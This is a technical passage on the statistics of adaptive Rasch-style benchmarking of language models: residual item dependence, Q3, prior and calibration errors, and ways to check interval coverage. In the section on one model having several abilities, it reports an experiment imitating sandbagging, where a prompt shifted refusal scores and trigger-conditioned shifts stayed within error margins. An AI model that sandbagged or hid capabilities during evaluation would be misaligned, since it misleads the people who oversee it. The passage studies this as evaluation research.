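If local independence fails, the credible interval is too narrow even when every difficulty and the response curve are right, because the posterior counts some of the evidence more than once.

Answers to two items correlate across models in any benchmark, because strong models tend to get both right. In their paper on faulty benchmark items, Truong and colleagues split the covariance between two items into a part due to differences in ability and a part that remains among models of equal ability. The first part alone gives two items of difficulty 0 a correlation of 0.17 across models with standard normal abilities. Local independence requires only that the second part be zero. If it isn't, the items have residual dependence.

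Using earlier answers to choose the next item is harmless, because the selection probabilities cancel from the posterior. But under residual dependence, earlier answers help predict the next answer even once ability is given. The score S is then no longer a martingale, and the coverage results for long tests no longer apply.

### Where residual dependence comes from

A language model that answers each item in a separate context draws fresh random numbers every time, which suggests that its answers are independent given the prompts. Khalaf and colleagues report that an experiment supports this for repeated queries of a single prompt. This does not establish the independence that the Rasch model assumes, because the model takes account only of ability and item difficulty, not of the prompt.

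Suppose two items come from one template and both have difficulty 0. Half of all models with ability 0 can apply the template's trick and solve each item 80% of the time, while the other half solve each 20% of the time. Every answer is a separate random draw, and the average chance of success is 50%, as the Rasch model implies. Yet a model with ability 0 that gets the first item right has a 68% chance of getting the second right. The residual correlation between the items is 0.36, and repeated queries of one prompt could not detect it.

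Items that share a reading passage can be dependent even once ability is given, because a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) describes local dependence that may arise even when items share only incidental content, meaning details irrelevant to the skill under test.

Items that look quite different can be dependent because they share a subskill. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) treats university courses as items and grades as answers. When simulated grades depended on two skills instead of one, every method left more pairs of courses with suspicious residual correlations. A method that did not model a second skill left about 124 such pairs out of 190. The extra trait may be one that nobody meant to measure. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues,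 2026) gives the example of format adherence. If some models reliably put their answers in the required format and others do not, all items with that format become dependent.

Leaks also create groups, because a model may get a whole batch of questions right, regardless of difficulty, if the batch was in its training data. Suppose a model has memorized a fifth of the items at every difficulty. An adaptive test then settles at the difficulty where the model gets half of all items right, which means it solves 37.5% of the items it hasn't memorized. The ability estimate is therefore 0.51 logits too high, and adding more items from the same bank does not correct it.

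In all these cases the model's draws are still independent. They stop being independent if an evaluator puts several items into one context, where the model can read its earlier answers, or gives an agent several tasks in one run. A broken tool or a misunderstood instruction can then make the agent fail every later task. Suppose the agent fails every task in one run out of ten and solves each task 56% of the time in the other runs, for an overall rate of 50%. Two tasks from the same run then have a residual correlation of 0.11.

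Evaluators have to use models' answers to measure how strongly items depend on each other, because the text of the items does not show it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often make invalid inferences in proofs that they reject when given the same inferences in isolation. Two items about the same inference may therefore depend on each other less than their content suggests.

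### How much the interval shrinks

The cost of residual dependence follows from a short calculation. Suppose a test has n items, all matched to the model's ability, in groups of m. The residual x − p of each answer has variance ¼. Two residuals from the same group have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρ/4, and residuals from different groups are uncorrelated. The sum of the residuals in one group contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, which gives it the variance

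(m/4) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

There are n/m groups, so the variance of S is (n/4) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The error of the ability estimate is about S/I, where the information I is n/4. Its variance is therefore

(4/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

while the test reports 4/n. Survey statisticians know the factor in brackets as the design effect.

In a test of 40 items in eight groups of five with ρ = 0.3, a right answer on one item raises the chance of a right answer on another in its group from 50% to 65%. The true variance of the ability estimate is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times the reported variance, so the true standard error is 1.48 times the reported one. A 95% interval then contains the true ability about 81% of the time, and the 40 items provide as much information as about 18 independent ones.

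| Items per group | Factor, ρ = 0.1 | Coverage | Factor, ρ = 0.3 | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.1 | 94% | 1.3 | 91% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 90% | 2.2 | 81% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 84% | 3.7 | 69% |
| 20 | 2.9 | 75% | 6.7 | 55% |

For the agent that loses one run in ten, ten tasks per run give a factor of 2.0 and coverage of 83%. Adding more groups of the same size makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the coverage. The coverage figures use the normal approximation and do not come from a published study.

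One large group of related items lowers coverage more than several small groups do. If 20 of the 40 items belong to one group with ρ = 0.3 and the other 20 are unrelated, the factor is 3.85 and coverage falls to 68%.

The same formula applies when repeated answers to one item are counted as separate items. In the earlier example with success rates of 90% and 10%, two answers to the same item have a residual correlation of 0.64, so ten samples per item give a factor of 6.8.

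If the items are equally informative, the factor is 1 + (n − 1)r for any pattern of dependence, where r is the average residual correlation over all pairs of items in the test. In the eight groups of five, only 80 of the 780 pairs are dependent, so r is 0.031.

### How adaptive selection gathers related items

Small groups of related items have little effect on a short test if its items are drawn at random. Suppose a bank has 1,000 items, made from 200 templates with five variants each, and responses to variants of the same template have a correlation of ρ = 0.3 once ability is given. In a random draw of 40 items, each item shares its template with only 0.16 others on average. This multiplies the variance of the ability estimate by 1.05, and a 95% credible interval still has 94% coverage.

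An adaptive test chooses items by difficulty, and variants of a template that differ only in names or numbers often have nearly the same difficulty. If the difficulties in the bank follow a standard normal distribution, the 40 items closest in difficulty to the ability of a model of average ability span only a tenth of a logit. When each template's variants all have the same difficulty, those 40 items consist of eight complete templates, and the credible intervals' coverage is 81%. Picking at random from the five most informative items, as ATLAS does, may not prevent such clustering, because all five could come from one template.

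If the bank's discriminations are estimated, calibration may also overestimate them for related items, because responses to these items agree more than ability explains. The selection rule then gives those items priority.

### Measuring dependence with Q3

The usual measure of residual dependence is the Q3 statistic, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. It requires many models to have answered the same items. The evaluator estimates each model's ability, then subtracts the model's predicted chance of success on each item from its score on that item. The difference is the residual, and Q3 for a pair of items is the correlation between their residuals across models. A positive value means that models that do better than predicted on one item tend to do so on the other.

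Q3 is biased even when items are independent, because the evaluator has only an estimate of ability. The maximum-likelihood estimate in the Rasch model makes the expected number of right answers equal to the actual number, so each AI model's residuals sum to zero. If one residual is positive, the others must sum to a negative number. With n items, the Q3 values therefore average about −1/(n − 1), or −0.01 for 100 items.

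An evaluator can avoid this by leaving the two items out when estimating ability, but that causes the opposite bias. If the ability estimate is too low, the model does better than predicted on both items, so the average Q3 is about +0.01 with 100 items. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which examines pairs of grading criteria, allows for such bias by simulating data that satisfy local independence exactly, passing them through the same steps as the real data, and taking the 95th percentile of the absolute Q3 values as the threshold. If the criteria are independent, this threshold flags 5% of pairs.

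A simpler adjustment subtracts the average Q3 from every value. A common rule flags pairs whose Q3 is at least 0.2 above the average. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports two such pairs in its human reference data, so it does not claim that local dependence is absent. However, if every pair of items had the same residual correlation, the adjusted values would all be zero and any dependence would go undetected.

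### What ATLAS found

Li and colleagues calculated Q3 for the five item banks of ATLAS, but not the last two columns of the table. Those columns apply the factor 1 + (n − 1)r, with the mean Q3 as r. In the first, n is the average length of an ATLAS test with a target standard error of 0.1, and in the second, n is 1,000 items.

| Benchmark | Mean Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 | Items in test | Factor at that length | Factor at 1,000 items |
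| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 1.0% | 41 | 1.16 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.2% | 70 | 1.14 | 3.0 |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.8% | 70 | 1.48 | 8.0 |
| ARC | 0.011 | 1.1% | 89 | 1.97 | 12.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 2.1% | 48 | 1.52 | 12.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well at the level of the benchmark. They attribute the strongly dependent pairs to shared templates or overlapping topics. For short tests on HellaSwag and GSM8K, the figures support their conclusion if the mean Q3 is taken at face value, since a factor of 1.16 lowers coverage only to 93%. But after 1,000 HellaSwag items, coverage would be 62%. On ARC, a mean Q3 of 0.011 lowers coverage to 84% after just 89 items.

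The mean Q3 is weak evidence for or against independence. In a Rasch fit it would be close to zero no matter how dependent the items were, because the residuals add up to zero. The three-parameter fit in ATLAS constrains the mean less exactly but has a similar effect. If all items in a bank share some feature that helps certain models, the fit gives those models higher abilities, and no residual correlation remains. The intervals may then be correct for the ability the bank measures but wrong for the one the evaluator had in mind. Comparing short tests with the full bank would not reveal the difference, since both include the shared feature.

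This may be why Q3 does not explain the errors that Li and colleagues observed. The short tests agreed best with the full bank on ARC and TruthfulQA, which have the highest mean Q3, and less well on GSM8K, which has the lowest.

An interval's validity depends on the dependence between items that appear in the same test, but Li and colleagues report Q3 only for the whole bank. A random draw of 41 HellaSwag items has 820 pairs, of which about eight would have an adjusted Q3 above 0.20. If adaptive selection raised the share of dependent pairs to 10%, with a correlation of 0.25 each, the variance would be 2.0 times what independence implies, and coverage would be 83%. It is unknown whether this happens, but ATLAS does draw heavily on a small part of the bank. The tests of two models shared 11% of their items on average, whereas random draws would have shared less than 1%.

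### Weak dependence in long tests

Dependence too weak to notice in a short test can ruin a long one. If every pair of items in a test has residual correlation r, the variance of the ability estimate is

(4/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r],

which approaches 4r as n grows, not zero. With r = 0.004, the standard error never falls below 0.13 logits, and no number of items can provide more information than 250 independent ones. The estimate is no longer consistent, and coverage goes to zero, as it does when the difficulties share an error.

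Even a very small effect shared across items can make the credible interval too narrow. Suppose every item in a test uses the same answer format, and the format shifts each model's log-odds of success by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. The residual correlation between items is then about 0.02, far below the usual threshold of 0.2 for flagging dependence, but a 95% interval from 100 items contains the intended ability only 73% of the time.

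Psychometricians have long known that exact local independence is unrealistic. In 1990 William Stout proposed a weaker condition, essential independence, which allows some dependence if the average size of the residual covariances across all item pairs goes to zero as the test gets longer. In 1991 Brian Junker extended the idea to items with more than two possible scores and to likelihood-based ability estimates.

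Groups of fixed size satisfy this condition. With eight groups of five items, about 10% of the pairs are dependent. The share falls to 1% with 80 groups and 0.1% with 800. As groups are added, the average covariance goes to zero and so does the variance of the estimate, so the estimate still converges to the true ability.

A consistent ability estimate can still have credible intervals with the wrong coverage. When items come in groups of five with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 within each group, coverage stays at 81% however long the test is. Consistency requires the average correlation r between items to go to zero as the number of items n grows, but correct coverage requires n × r to go to zero. A 100-item test therefore needs r well below 0.01, and a 1,000-item test needs r well below 0.001.

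### Dependence across benchmarks

Local independence can fail in more ways when a bank combines several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues tested this on more than 4,000 entries from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. In each of 400 repetitions, they drew a small set of items from every benchmark and fitted six statistical models of what the items measure. The simplest had one general ability, as the Rasch model does. The bifactor model, which added a separate ability for each benchmark, fitted significantly better in every repetition.

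For each hypothesis, they then tested whether pairs of items were still related. The test measures how steeply the fit would improve if the model allowed a residual correlation between two items, and it also estimates that correlation. Dependent pairs remained under all six hypotheses, including the best-fitting one.

With thousands of models, such tests can detect very weak correlations. With 3,000 independent models, the standard error of a correlation is 0.018, so a correlation of 0.05 is significant. Hardy and colleagues report the size of the dependence mainly between benchmarks, so their results do not give a value of r for a single-benchmark test. They do show that one ability is not enough to model a test that draws on all six benchmarks.

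Drawing the same number of items from each benchmark would remove only part of the dependence between items. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the items among the benchmarks, the bifactor model's comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. Much of the dependence must therefore come from features shared by items in different benchmarks.

Not all residual correlations between items are positive. All the hypotheses tended to overestimate how closely items from MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, were related to items from IFEval, a test of following instructions. Hardy and colleagues suggest that some training methods improve one skill at the expense of the other. Negative residual correlations reduce the variance factor, so if they outweighed the positive ones, the intervals for a mixed test could be wider than necessary.

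### When different models make the same mistakes

Khalaf and colleagues also discuss correlated errors between different language models, which are a separate issue from local independence. The likelihood for one model's ability contains only that model's answers, so other models' failures on the same items don't affect its interval.

Similarity between models affects calibration, which treats each model as independent evidence of an item's difficulty. Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, and Hardy and colleagues warn that this makes estimates look more precise than they are. They also found that the contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for the architecture, so a shared base model is not the only reason models resemble each other.

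The variance factor also applies to calibration, with models in place of items. Suppose 100 calibrating models come from ten families of ten, and the residuals of two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.3 on any item. The factor is then 3.7, so the 100 models provide as much information about an item's difficulty as 27 unrelated ones. For an item of difficulty 0, the standard error is 0.42 instead of 0.22. Like other calibration errors, the errors from related models do the most harm when a family shares a weakness on a whole group of items.

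Related models also make Q3 harder to interpret. If the 3,467 models that Li and colleagues used to calibrate HellaSwag were all independent, a Q3 of 0.20 would be 12 standard errors from zero, and chance could not explain the 1% of pairs above that value. But if the models provided only as much information as 130 independent ones, chance alone would put about 1% of pairs above 0.20, even if the items were independent.

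## Does a fixed ability distribution describe AI models?

An evaluator who uses a fixed ability distribution assumes that the prior matches the models to be tested, that items are as difficult for new models as for the older ones used in calibration, and that each model has a single ability throughout the test. Each assumption can fail without the others. Adding items corrects for a wrong prior but makes wrong difficulties more harmful, and it cannot show what ability a model would have in another setting. The coverage figures and worked examples below are calculations, mostly from the normal approximation, and not published results.

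### Why released models are not a random sample

Bayesian validity requires that the next model's ability be drawn from the prior. Takayama and Shimizu describe the population of language models as evolving and nonrandomly selected, and warn that including more models does not reveal the population's overall ability distribution. Developers choose what to release, and anyone can upload a fine-tuned copy of an existing model, so the abilities on a leaderboard partly reflect which base models people choose to fine-tune. The 1,000 models in the MMLU audit described earlier came from only 50 combinations of base family and size.

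Li and colleagues dropped the weakest models, those below the 0.1st percentile, before calibrating ATLAS, to bring the abilities closer to a normal distribution. Dropping them makes the fit more stable, but a normal prior that suits the remaining models may not suit the next model tested.

Ability also rises over time. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6,612 saved versions of language models on ten benchmarks and found that estimated ability increases linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Within a line of models, each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same number of logits and moves ability further above a fixed prior mean.

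After a sudden jump in ability, a prior based on earlier models would be centred far too low for the new ones. Suppose the earlier models solve 1% of a set of equally difficult items and a later model solves 79%, an increase of 5.9 logits. A normal prior centred on the earlier models, with a standard deviation of 1 logit, would place the later model about six standard deviations above its mean.

Changes over half a year can be much smaller. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a baseline that predicted that each of 16 new models would have the average ability of models from the preceding half-year. Its mean squared error was 1.37 over four subject areas and 2.14 in coding. If those ability units are logits, a prior centred on the preceding half-year's average, with a standard deviation of 1, would lower average coverage after 30 matched items by less than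 two percentage points, even in coding.

An evaluator who mainly tests the strongest models cannot rely much on average coverage. Even in a fixed standard normal population, the best of 1,000 models would have an ability of about 3.2 on average, where coverage is only 82% after 30 matched items. Using the same prior for every model also leaves out evidence that a particular model is likely to be strong, such as that it is newer or used more compute.

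Calibration is also least precise at the top of the scale. If the calibrating models have standard normal abilities, only about 3 in 100 solve an item of difficulty 4, and an estimate of its difficulty from 100 models has a standard error of 0.6 logits. Items that every model fails are usually dropped from the bank. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, removed all items on which the models' results did not vary. Such items cannot distinguish among those models, but they may be needed to measure the next one.

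The remaining items can soon become too easy. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public safety leaderboard. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average. Under the Rasch model, an item that a model passes 93% of the time gives about a quarter of the information of one it passes half the time.

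### What a longer test can correct

With enough informative items, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem ensures that the credible interval is correct even for a model six standard deviations from the prior mean. The theorem does not ensure this when the item difficulties are wrong, because those errors shift the likelihood.

The table compares coverage when a model's ability is six logits above the prior mean with coverage when the selected items are 0.3 logits easier for the new model than their difficulties in the item bank. The right-hand column uses a flat prior.

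| Matched items | Prior centred six logits too low | Difficulties 0.3 logits too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 46% | 87% |
| 100 | 79% | 68% |
| 400 | 91% | 15% |

Even a very large error in the prior matters less as the test gets longer, but a modest error in the item difficulties eventually makes the credible interval invalid. The prior is the bigger problem at 30 items, and the difficulties are the bigger problem at 100.

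The middle column is too optimistic for a real adaptive test, because the test's ability estimate starts at the prior mean and has to rise to the model's level. Thirty right answers in a row would leave the estimate below 5.5, so a short test ends before it has given many items at that level.

The bank may not have such items. If every item is three logits too easy, 30 of them give 1.4 units of information in total. A standard normal prior contributes 1 unit, so it has almost as much weight as the answers.

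Results on whole benchmarks also suggest that a few scores from a new model can make up for an outdated starting point. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models, ending with GPT-5.1, using only data from models released earlier plus a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. A few scores from the new model improved the predictions more than adding older models did. These results don't test whether credible intervals are valid.

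### Do difficulties carry over to new models?

Under the Rasch model, item difficulties are the same for every group of AI models, apart from the choice of zero point. Takayama and Shimizu point out that an evaluator who uses one set of item properties for different groups relies on this assumption, called measurement invariance.

If every item becomes easier by the same amount, the new models have higher ability. A problem arises when some items become easier relative to others. Suppose half the items in a bank test recall and half test multistep reasoning, and both halves were equally hard for the models used in calibration. For a new kind of model, the reasoning items are one logit easier relative to the recall items. If 80% of the items near its ability are reasoning items, the adaptive test gives an estimate about 0.3 logits higher than an even mix would. The right-hand column of the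 table shows this error.

Psychometricians look for such changes by comparing test-takers of equal ability from different groups. If the groups succeed at different rates on an item, the item shows differential item functioning. Stewart and colleagues applied this method to HarmBench, using 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability to refuse harmful requests, and found several items on which models in the same band behaved differently depending on the developer.

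Matching the models on narrower abilities, such as refusing requests in one harm category, removed most of these differences. This is probably because the overall score combines several abilities, and the developers' models have different strengths and weaknesses across them. But with 11 Anthropic models spread over three bands, the method can detect only large differences, so when an item isn't flagged, that is weak evidence that it is equally difficult for both groups.

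Li and colleagues used ARC to test more directly whether ATLAS works on models unlike those used for calibration. In one test, they withheld the 321 models of the Mixtral family, which have a different architecture from most of the others, and calibrated on the remaining 3,296. In another, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 released later. The table gives their results for a target standard error of 0.1. The implied coverage is an inference that assumes normal errors.

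| Models tested | Average ability error | Implied coverage | Average error in predicted full-bank score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random split | 0.084 | 94% | 3.2 points |
| Unseen family | 0.091 | 91% | 4.4 points |
| Later releases | 0.126 | 79% | 4.4 points |

Li and colleagues conclude that the calibration transfers reasonably well. This is fair for the average error, but the drop in the intervals' coverage to 79% on later models is serious. The errors are also uneven, as they were on WinoGrande. The published standard error of 0.012 for the average error implies a root-mean-square error of about 0.25 for later models, two and a half times the target, so coverage for most of them is probably better than 79%.

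The ability errors may understate the problem, because the full-bank reference also uses the old difficulties. If a large part of the bank had leaked into the later models' training data, the adaptive and full-bank estimates would both be too high and could still agree.

The full-bank score is a more reliable reference because it does not depend on estimated difficulties. Measured against it, errors for the unseen family were as large as those for the later models, and more than a third larger than on the random split.

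### Models stronger than any seen before

A leaderboard's later models are not necessarily much better than its earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) created a larger gap in ability in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 ways of predicting a full benchmark score from a few items, using 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. In one experiment, they split the models at random. In the other, they calibrated on the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%.

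Two of the methods used item response models with items chosen in advance. The table gives the average error in percentage points for these and three others.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
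| Item response model combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Prediction with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Every method in the table beat the plain average for similar models, but only the method in the last row did for stronger models. That method predicts the new model's answers to unseen items from earlier models' answers, then corrects the predictions using their average error on the random items the new model did answer. Because the correction uses the new model's own answers, poor predictions make the result less precise but do not bias it in large samples.

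The item response models failed much less badly than regression, but they became less accurate than the plain average, and the gap grew with the number of items. Averaged over the benchmarks, the simpler model's errors were 16% larger than the plain average's with 50 items and 40% larger with 200. Shifted item properties would produce this pattern, because extra items reduce random error but not the error from the shift. Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation, and their methods were neither adaptive nor designed to report intervals.

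*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated the comparison on seven datasets, giving each new model 10% of the items. When the new models were stronger than the old ones, the plain average again beat every other method except the corrected prediction.

A change in how models work may matter more than an increase in their strength. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether language models acting as judges could estimate ability from transcripts of correctly solved items. With late-2024 models as the reference, the judges underestimated the mathematical ability of five reasoning models from early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three models from the same period without extended reasoning. In the study's main evaluation, on later models, the judges'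 errors did not grow as new models moved further above the strongest reference model. These estimates come from transcripts, so they do not show how far item difficulties shifted, but they suggest that a method can work through several releases and then fail on a new kind of model.

### Adding items beyond the calibrated range

An evaluator can try to extend the item bank when a model is stronger than the models used to calibrate the bank. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a Rasch test that does this. It covers refusing harmful requests, avoiding needless refusals, following instructions with constraints, and resisting sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). Nine reference models calibrate each scale by answering every item 40 times.

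A new model first takes an ordinary adaptive test. If its estimated ability is outside the range of the reference models, a search program makes new items by adding complications, such as a role-play frame or a length limit, to basic requests. It favours combinations that the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then answer the new items, which places these items on the old scale, and the program estimates the new model's ability again.

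Wang, Yu and Zhang tried the method on five models from families absent from the reference group. Of the 20 abilities they estimated, one for each model on each of four scales, seven fell outside the calibrated range. Inside the range, the adaptive estimates differed from those based on all the original items by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average, depending on the scale. Outside it, the average difference was 0.38 to 0.74 logits on three scales and 0.09 on the fourth, where the only model outside the range was close to its edge.

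Adding items did not always make the estimates agree. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had an estimated resistance to sycophancy of 1.78 in the adaptive test and 3.13 on all the original items. The top of the calibrated range was 2.18, so the adaptive estimate alone would have given no reason to add items. After the search added 50 items, the estimate was 2.35 when they were combined with the items from the adaptive test and 2.96 when they were combined with all the original items. The stated standard errors, 0.040 and 0.022, are far too small to explain a difference of 0.61, especially since both estimates use the same 50 new items.

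The standard errors are so small because they are calculated as if the difficulties were known and repeated answers to an item were separate evidence. The difficulties are less certain than that. When Wang, Yu and Zhang left out one reference model at a time, difficulties typically moved by about 0.1 logits, but one item in twenty moved by at least a threshold that ranged from 0.34 to 0.52 logits across scales. The typical shift was 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as in simulations where the Rasch model held exactly.

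Calibrating the new items also depends on the least certain part of the response curve. On the scale for refusing harmful requests, the best reference model had an ability of 1.05, but the new items for the strongest newcomer needed difficulties near 3.3. The best reference model would pass such an item about 10% of the time and the weakest about 2%. If the true slope were 0.7 instead of 1, estimating the item's difficulty from the best reference model's answers would give a value almost 0.7 logits too low. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation solves the shortage of hard items, but its intervals outside the old range rely on the Rasch curve where there is little data to check it.

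### One model, several abilities

A credible interval describes the model's ability in the setting of the test, which includes the prompt, tools, output limits and software. The same weights can have a different ability in another setting.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much a system prompt can change a model's estimated ability on HarmBench, where a refusal counts as a right answer. They used the prompt to tell the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This imitates sandbagging, in which a model deliberately misrepresents its abilities or behaviour during an evaluation. Estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits, and by up to 3.94. The median rise is more than five standard errors in a 40-item Rasch test.

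The interval can still be correct for the model under that prompt. If the whole profile of answers shifts, the record looks much like that of an honest model with a different ability, so the posterior does not reveal the shift. A model that hid a dangerous capability would produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. When the instruction took effect only in the model's weakest harm category or after a trigger phrase, the estimate moved by 0.24 to 0.35 logits, within the margin of error of a 40-item test.

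Tools can change the item difficulties as well as a model's ability. A calculator makes arithmetic questions easier but not reading questions, so an item bank calibrated without tools has the wrong relative difficulties for a model with a calculator.

The amount of computation allowed per item matters too. Suppose an agent may make ten independent attempts at a task and succeeds if any of them is right. As Truong and colleagues note in their work on scaling laws, a chance of p on one attempt then becomes

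1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 50% when p is 6.7%, on items 2.6 logits above the agent's single-attempt ability. Ten attempts therefore raise the agent's ability by 2.6 logits without any change to the model. The success curve is also 1.34 times as steep at that point as a Rasch curve is at 50%, so a Rasch interval based on single-attempt difficulties would be somewhat too wide. Longer reasoning may not have the same effect as repeated attempts, but the limit on its length is also part of the test setting. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues capped every answer at 1,024 tokens, so their estimates apply to models under that cap.

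Contamination, the leaking of test items into training data, can grow over time as items circulate online. If a new model has memorized a fifth of the items, as in the earlier example, and an older model of equal capability was not trained on them, a long enough test will show clear progress even though capability has not improved.

A model's behaviour can also change without notice while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list several causes for models behind a hosted interface, including routing to a different provider, storing the weights at lower precision, and changing the software that runs the model.

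If a model changes between two tests, each interval may be correct for the version tested, but if it changes during a test, the interval may describe neither version. Suppose a model has ability 0 for the first 50 items and ability 1 for the next 50. The estimate will be near 0.5, and the 95% interval will extend about 0.39 on each side. The interval will contain the old ability in about 29% of runs and the new one in another 29%.

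## How can an evaluator check and repair the intervals?

An evaluator can measure the intervals' coverage directly if many models have already answered every item in the bank. Public leaderboards have such records, and the evaluator can replay an adaptive test on them without making new queries. Figures below without a named source are direct calculations, mostly from the normal approximation.

### Replaying the test on stored answers

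1. Set aside whole families of models and, in a second run, all models released after some date.
2. Calibrate the bank on the remaining models only. This includes deciding which items to drop and choosing the prior.
3. Run the adaptive test on each held-out model. When the rule picks an item, look up the stored answer.
4. Calculate a reference value from the model's other answers or from the full bank.
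5. Record whether the interval contains the reference and, if not, on which side it lies.
6. Count the misses separately by ability level, family and release period, and repeat the whole procedure with longer and shorter tests.

An evaluator can run the same program on simulated models whose abilities are known and whose answers follow the response model exactly. In that run, only the prior, the selection rule, the stopping rule or the shortness of the test can cause intervals to miss the true ability. If coverage is right for simulated models and wrong for real ones, the problem is in the items or the response curve.

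The pattern of misses narrows the search further:

| Pattern of misses | Probable fault | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong models come out too low, less so in longer tests | Prior centred too low | Wider or newer prior |
| Misses on one side, more of them in longer tests | Difficulties share an error | Joint posterior, new calibration |
| Misses on both sides, at a steady rate however long the test | Wrong slope or related items | Better curve, group effects, template limits |
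| Misses mostly near a threshold | Test stops when the answer looks clear | Always-valid interval |

### How many held-out models are enough?

Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish 95% coverage from 85%. The table gives a number of misses that would suggest that coverage is too low, and the chance of reaching that number, assuming the models are independent.

| Held-out models | Alarm at | Chance if coverage is 95% | Chance if coverage is 85% |
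| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4 misses | 2% | 35% |
| 50 | 6 misses | 4% | 78% |
| 100 | 10 misses | 3% | 94% |

The evaluator needs at least about 50 models at each ability level, because an average over all levels could hide a failure among the strongest models. Four levels therefore require about 200 models.

Intervals for related models tend to miss together, because the models share strengths and are affected by the same errors in the item bank. If 200 held-out models come from 20 families of ten, and misses within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the variance factor for groups is 3.7 and the 200 models count as about 54 independent ones. A single held-out family of 300 models would count as about three. The evaluator should therefore resample whole families when estimating the uncertainty of the coverage figure.

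### Error in the reference

A model's true ability is unknown, so the reference used to check the interval is itself an estimate. The evaluator can split the bank at random, run the adaptive test on one half and estimate the reference from the other. If the test's standard error is 0.20 and the reference's is 0.10, their difference has a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.22. The evaluator should count how often the two estimates lie within 1.96 × 0.22 = 0.44 of each other. Checking whether the ordinary interval of ±0.39 contains the reference would make a correct 95% interval appear to have only 92% coverage.

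If the reference comes from the full bank, the variances subtract, as in the ATLAS comparison. With the same two standard errors, a correct interval would seem to have 98% coverage, and an interval that is somewhat too narrow could pass the check.

Both corrections rely on the reference's stated standard error, which is too small when items are related. The full-bank score avoids this problem because the evaluator can count it exactly. To get an interval for that score from the adaptive test, the computer draws an ability from the posterior, simulates the model's responses to the items it did not answer, and adds the number it got right on the test. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a distribution whose middle 95% should contain the counted score. This checks the difficulties and the curve together, but it would miss a feature shared by the whole bank.

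### Repairing the prior

The easiest repair is a wider prior. With 30 matched items, increasing the prior's standard deviation from 1 logit to 3 raises coverage at ability 3 from 84% to 95% and widens the interval by only 6%. For a model six logits above the prior mean, coverage rises from 46% to between 94% and 95%. These figures assume that the bank has items at the model's level.

Lengthening the test is a less reliable way to remove the prior's influence. Du and colleagues warn that a wrong prior fades only as fast as the posterior becomes normal, which can be logarithmically slow in efficient bandit algorithms. The prior fades much faster in a Rasch test with matched items, because each item adds the same information. If the item bank is too easy for the model, information again accumulates slowly.

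The evaluator could instead centre the prior on the ability predicted from the model's release date or training compute. This keeps the interval narrow when the prediction is good. But two models with identical answers may then get different estimates, which makes the prior awkward for a public ranking.

### Carrying the calibration error forward

When item difficulties are uncertain, the evaluator can treat them as unknowns alongside ability. Van der Linden and Ren (2020), in *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Bayesian Adaptive Testing*, present an algorithm that samples from the joint posterior of ability and item parameters during the test, and uses the samples both to score the test-taker and to choose items. They report running times comparable to those of methods that fix the parameters, so computing time is no longer a good reason to ignore calibration error.

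The repaired interval is wider, by about 40% after 100 items in the earlier example, where the hard items share an error of 0.2 logits. Only calibrating the items on more models would remove the difference.

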